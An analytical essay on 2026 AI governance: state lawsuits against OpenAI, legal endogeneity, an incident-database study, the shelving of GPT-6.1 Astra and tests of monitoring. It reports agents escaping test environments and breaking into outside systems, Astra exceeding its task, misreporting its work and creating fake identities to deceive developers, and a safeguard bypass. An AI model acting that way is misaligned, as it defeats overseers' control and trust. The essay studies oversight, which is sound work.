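American authorities have mostly used consumer protection laws to respond to AI incidents in 2026. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, opened an inquiry into leading AI developers. At the start of October, Duball wrote in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the inquiry was likely to escalate. Later that month, CBS News reported that the FTC had confirmed sending subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. The inquiry does not mean that either company broke the law.

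By mid-November, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The Florida Attorney General's Office sued under the state's deceptive practices act and judge-made common law. The states allege that the chatbot harms children, gives dangerous medical advice and encourages paranoia and suicide. OpenAI says it has built protections for children and will keep improving the model. Even if every allegation were true, most of these harms would fall far below SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk.

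California's lawsuit over how OpenAI develops its models relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on *public nuisance*, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. The state alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models, tested them in a flawed environment and missed or ignored signs that the models had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict controls and constant monitoring.

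The case shows how hard detection remains even after an investigation begins. OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The California Attorney General's Office also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with the office and published detailed technical and independent reports. It also said the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

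The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The total would depend mostly on how the court counts violations. It would be $400,000 if the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, and $500 million if it counted each of 100,000 misled customers.

California is also seeking restitution and any profits OpenAI made from the alleged practices. Taking away those profits would weaken the incentive to release early in the earlier calculation, because a company could no longer count on keeping its gains. Above all, the state wants court orders requiring OpenAI to change its practices. Before the lawsuit, OpenAI had announced more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. A court order could make such changes compulsory and prevent the company from quietly reversing them.

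In November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies under the same Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites incidents at several developers, including one in which an AI agent submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police. Using that law avoids SB 53's rule that only the Attorney General can sue. But private parties suing under the older law must generally show that the conduct cost them money or property, which may be difficult for groups that mainly campaign on behalf of the public.

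Older laws have no compute threshold and no short list of reportable incidents, so California could use them in response to the Hugging Face attack even though SB 53 did not apply. But a court case may take years, usually begins after the harm, and requires a judge to decide what safeguards would have been adequate for an experimental model. Deception claims also depend on what a company told the public, so, like SB 53, they give companies a reason to promise less.

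### When companies shape the meaning of the law

If a law does not define adequate safeguards, courts may adopt the industry's own definition. In *Working Law* (2016), the sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that the content of a law can come from the organisations it regulates, a process she called *legal endogeneity*. Unlike lobbying, which changes a law before it passes, this process changes its meaning afterwards.

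Edelman studied American laws against discrimination at work. The process has four steps:

1. A legislature passes a vague law. It forbids employers to discriminate, for example, but doesn't specify what they must do to comply.
2. Employers want to show that they are complying, so lawyers and personnel managers design visible procedures, such as an equal opportunity policy, a training course and a complaints office.
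3. The procedures spread until most people in the field regard them as what a responsible employer does. Many employers adopt them sincerely.
4. An employee sues, and the court treats the complaints office as evidence of fair treatment without examining how it handles complaints. Other employers learn that having the office is enough.

By the end of this process, a law against discrimination has in practice become a law requiring a complaints office. This is most likely when a law is ambiguous, its results are hard to measure, and specialists interpret it for the people it regulates. AI law meets all three conditions. SB 53 does not define an acceptable level of risk, nobody can easily measure a catastrophe that did not happen, and developers depend on lawyers, auditors and safety consultants to interpret their duties.

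There is some evidence of the early steps in Edelman's account. Developers published safety frameworks before any state required them, and legislators then built laws around the practice. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus on this approach in California, New York and Illinois, and in bills elsewhere. However, these legislatures openly chose to require frameworks, whereas Edelman describes a less visible process in which a court or regulator accepts a procedure as proof that a company has met a broader duty.

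There is still very little evidence of that last step. No American court appears to have decided whether having a safety framework counts as adequate care. New York City's regulator accepted many weak audits of hiring software, but its lack of expertise and money could explain this just as well. The European rulings on Uber and SCHUFA are evidence against it, because the judges did not accept that simply having human review was enough.

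California's lawsuit could be an early test. The state alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, and OpenAI may respond by pointing to its frameworks, safety committee and published reports. If the court accepted these as proof of reasonable care without asking whether anyone was monitoring the agents in July, it would be doing what Edelman described. Illinois's audits could lead to the same result from 2027 if judges treated a clean audit as proof of safety when the auditor had checked only whether the company followed its own rules.

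## How can anyone tell whether a governance measure works?

A court that wanted more evidence than a clean audit would have to ask what the company would have done without the audit, which nobody can observe. Failures sometimes become visible, but when a measure works, the harm doesn't happen and often nobody records anything.

A period without incidents is also hard to interpret. Suppose a hospital installs a control meant to stop its AI agent from changing prescriptions wrongly, and a year passes without a wrong change. If the agent would otherwise have averaged five such errors a year, an error-free year would happen by luck less than 1% of the time. If it would have averaged one every two years, an error-free year would happen by luck about 61% of the time. An error-free year is therefore strong evidence that the control works if the errors are frequent, but almost no evidence if they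 are rare, as the catastrophes that SB 53 covers are.

### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring of documents | Whether an organisation has promised anything definite | Whether it keeps the promise |
| Field checks | Whether an outsider can find the notice, audit or safeguard | Whether a missing one is a breach |
| Interviews and surveys | Why people follow a rule or get around it | Whether the AI system changed as a result |
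| Controlled experiments | Whether a measure changes behaviour in the conditions tested | Whether it does so at work, under other pressures |
| Incident records | That a type of failure happens, and sometimes how | How often it happens, or how much harm a measure prevented |
| Before-and-after comparison | Whether conduct changed when a measure began | Whether something else at the time caused the change |

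Much of the research on AI governance is of the first three kinds, such as scoring safety frameworks and searching for New York's hiring audits. Controlled experiments come closest to showing whether a measure works because they compare a system with and without it. Shin did this by taking a tool away from AI models and checking their action logs.

Legislatures rarely run randomized experiments, but they could phase in a law by having a random half of companies start a year early. This might work well for a hiring law that covers thousands of employers. The experiment would reveal very little about a law like SB 53, whose heaviest duties fall on a handful of developers, because one company's bad year could decide the result.

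### A study of 480 incidents

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (May 2026), Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz examined whether the duties that apply after a system's release leave any trace when the system fails. They started with 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. They kept incidents from 2020 to 2026 and removed deliberate misuse, scams, copyright disputes and other cases that didn't fit, which left 480.

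Software then searched the reports for keywords linked to nine provisions in the EU's AI Act, the EU's data protection law (the GDPR) and a risk management framework from NIST, a US standards agency. For example, it treated words about a recall, suspension or shutdown as evidence that an organisation had withdrawn its system. The software labelled each incident as compliant, partially compliant, non-compliant or lacking sufficient evidence.

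It flagged 47 of the 480 incidents (9.8%) as non-compliant under at least two of the three frameworks. Mumtaz and colleagues conclude that governance failures are systemic and not specific to one framework.

I'd be wary of that conclusion, mostly because of how the coding treats silence.

Under the AI Act, the study counts an incident as non-compliant if the reports contain no evidence of monitoring, which was true of 77.1%. Under the GDPR, it mostly treats missing evidence as insufficient to judge. Only nine of the 219 incidents to which the GDPR applied (4.1%) counted as non-compliant, so at least 38 of the 47 must have failed under both the AI Act and the NIST framework. The NIST framework is voluntary, and the AI Act's monitoring duty covers high-risk systems, whose rules don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Few of those 38 incidents, if any, can have legally breached either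 one. Mumtaz and colleagues say the coding is no substitute for a legal judgement.

The overlap may also be a coincidence. If 77% of incidents fail the AI Act provisions and 13% independently fail the NIST provisions, about 10% will fail both by chance. To show that failures are systemic, the researchers would need an overlap clearly larger than that.

In their most striking result, 87.5% of the 24 incidents that organisations found through their own monitoring were at least partially compliant with the AI Act's monitoring duty, compared with 5.3% of the incidents that outsiders found. But the coding used how an incident was discovered as one sign of monitoring, so incidents found by monitoring were almost certain to rate well. The researchers also acknowledge that the 24 may come from unusually well-run organisations, and that the database probably misses many problems that companies find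 and fix privately.

Those missing cases matter a great deal, because a database of failures cannot show how many failures a measure prevented. In this hypothetical example, one in ten AI systems develops a harmful fault:

| | Monitoring prevents 90% of harm | Monitoring prevents nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Systems with monitoring | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Systems without monitoring | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Incidents with monitoring | 10 | 100 |
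| Incidents without monitoring | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share of incidents without monitoring | 91% | 91% |

A researcher who saw only the incidents would find that 91% involved no monitoring, whether monitoring was excellent or useless. To tell which it was, the researcher would also need to know how many monitored systems never caused an incident.

The database is better at showing what happens after a failure becomes public. The software found signs of a recall, suspension or removal in 57.5% of the incidents, typically after harm had occurred and outsiders had applied pressure. The figure is rough because a keyword search may confuse a suspended system with a suspended employee, and the researchers have not yet compared the results with expert judgements. Still, it suggests that publicity often gets a system withdrawn, even where formal monitoring has failed or never existed.

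### Why did OpenAI shelve GPT-6.1 Astra?

A single case can be more informative than a database if the rule, the decision and the change all have dates. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and use it in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. On 28 September, it confirmed that it would not. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and telling users what work it had done (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*).

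The tests were probably the immediate cause of the decision, but there are other possible reasons, such as publicity, since a model too dangerous to release sounds impressive. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, anticipated this accusation and gave reasons to doubt it. Investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems, some users were promising to switch to Anthropic, and the news came a day before OpenAI's developer conference.

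A more plausible commercial explanation is that the model was a poor product. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did, so a company with no safety policy might have held it back too. OpenAI's reputation was already suffering because its agents had broken into outside systems, and another incident would have done more damage. California had opened an investigation that month, and releasing a model that had failed OpenAI's safety tests would have given the state useful evidence.

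These explanations are compatible, and the public evidence can't separate them. Jain mentioned a bar but didn't specify what score would meet it. If OpenAI set a numerical limit before testing and the model failed to meet it, the case that a binding rule constrained the company is much stronger than if executives looked at the results and decided they were bad enough to act on.

It is also unclear how much OpenAI gave up. Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* calls the decision a delay, and Jackson reports that OpenAI will use the same base model for future versions. Even so, users did not get the model OpenAI had planned to release to them in October.

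### The pause in August

OpenAI's earlier slowdown is easier to connect to a written rule, because its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for models with Critical capabilities even during development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that on 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities, and that it paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

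The pattern of the pause fits that rule. Some Astra training and testing already met the requirements and could continue. Eleven days later, a significant number of other tasks were still waiting to move to more secure environments, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first. If OpenAI had only wanted to look cautious, it could have chosen a less disruptive measure.

However, the Hugging Face break-in had happened only weeks earlier, and OpenAI gave both events as reasons for its changes. OpenAI also had to keep its staff. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists several recent departures, including the head of safety systems, and quotes Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom, who argued that without a pause, more researchers would have left.

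Anthropic is a rough comparison for OpenAI. Both companies were preparing to go public, and both had recently had models gain unauthorised access to outside systems. Yet Anthropic said that month that it did not need to pause if it followed its safeguards, so market pressure alone doesn't explain why OpenAI paused. The difference could come from the two companies' rules, but OpenAI's incident was also more alarming because its models escaped a test environment, whereas Anthropic had accidentally given its models internet access.

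It is unclear whether the extra work made Astra safer. OpenAI built tests from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face attack. According to OpenAI, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. But OpenAI designed the tests around a failure it already knew about. In simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models, Jackson reports. For example, it created fake identities to deceive developers. Astra often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, which makes both sets of results harder to interpret.

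### When a government changed a system in use

The clearest case of outside control is the US government's order against Anthropic. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the government barred foreign nationals from using them, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company shut off both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. It restored Fable on 1 July with a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases.

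Commercial motives can't explain the shutdown, because Anthropic lost the use of its newest products and disputed the reason for the order. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had reportedly resisted a request to withdraw Fable voluntarily (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Without the order, the models would almost certainly have stayed online. The reason for Anthropic's later promise to give the government early access to new models is less clear, since the company was preparing to list its shares and had good reason to avoid another fight.

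The order constrained the system, but it may not have reduced the danger much. Anthropic's tests found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws. Leading cybersecurity experts made the same argument, according to CIO Dive. The new filter also blocked more harmless coding requests. The government may have known something that Anthropic did not disclose, but outsiders had no way to check. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons, so the article could only give a probable legal basis, a 2018 law on export controls.

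The government also influenced OpenAI that month without a public order. It asked the company to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and Sam Altman told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's shutdown, so fear of receiving an order like Anthropic's may not explain OpenAI's cooperation.

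In Britain, the effect of regulation on Grok, xAI's chatbot, is harder to isolate. People were using Grok on the social network X to make sexual deepfakes of real people, including children. Ofcom (2026), the media regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Two days later, xAI restricted image editing for all users, as Reuters' *UK presses on with Grok deepfake probe despite Musk's climbdown* reported. The timing suggests that Ofcom influenced the decision, but xAI was also facing public anger, concern from regulators around the world and a forthcoming UK law against supplying such tools.

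The restrictions were also incomplete at first. On the morning after the announcement, Grok could reportedly still generate images of real people in swimwear in the UK, France and Belgium, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). Anyone with an account could check this by typing a request, and the result is much better evidence of whether the restrictions worked than the company's announcement.

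### Tests an outsider could ask for

Most governance measures are harder to check than Grok's image filter, but an outsider with some access could learn a lot in a few weeks.

One approach is to follow a single decision from the rule to the action. For GPT-6.1 Astra, an investigator would ask for the release plan, the pass mark, the test results, the record of the decision and proof that the launch stopped. The dates matter most, because a pass mark suggests that a rule constrained the company only if it was written before the results. A later date suggests that executives made a choice and then justified it. The investigator would need confidential documents and interviews with those involved, and should pick the decision at random, because a company would offer its best example.

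Another way to test a governance measure is to plant a known violation and see whether anyone catches it. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors finding worrying behaviour. If staff can't establish within a further 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. A tester could run an agent in a sealed environment, have it attempt a forbidden connection at an unannounced time, and measure how long the alert and the pause take. By the rule of three, a company that caught all of 60 planted violations could still have a true miss rate of about 5%. The tester needs a senior manager's permission and a safe way to insert the violation, but the staff who respond must not know about the test beforehand.

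Checking written claims against action logs requires less trust in anyone's account. OpenAI says it monitors every Astra run that involves software tools. An auditor could take the list of Astra runs from the system that allocates computing power and match it against the monitoring log. If the list contains 10,000 runs with tools and the log contains only 9,200 of them, 800 went unmonitored. The two records must come from separate systems, since otherwise a run could be missing from both. The auditor needs read-only access to run numbers, times and tool permissions, but not to the contents of the runs, so OpenAI would have little reason to refuse on grounds of secrecy.

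Counting how often a review has stopped anything can also help show whether it works. OpenAI, for example, now requires models to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use. It could publish how many models it evaluated, how many failed, and whether those that later passed did so because the model improved or because the standard changed. It could also publish how often its leaders rejected a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. It would need to publish only totals and clear definitions, though an auditor should check a sample against the original records.

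A review that never blocks anything may be useless, or it may have persuaded teams to fix problems beforehand. An auditor can help distinguish the two by submitting projects deliberately made unacceptable. If a committee that has approved all 200 of its previous projects also approves five of six planted ones, its record is not evidence that the earlier projects were good. A high number of rejections isn't automatically good either, since a committee that knows its rejections are being counted can reject trivial things.

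Outsiders can run some tests without permission. The New York State Comptroller's staff tested the city's complaint line by calling it, and researchers can test a public chatbot by using it. Outsiders need leverage to see internal records. A large customer could require access in its contract, a regulator could use a subpoena, and starting in 2027, Illinois's auditors may be able to ask for the logs.
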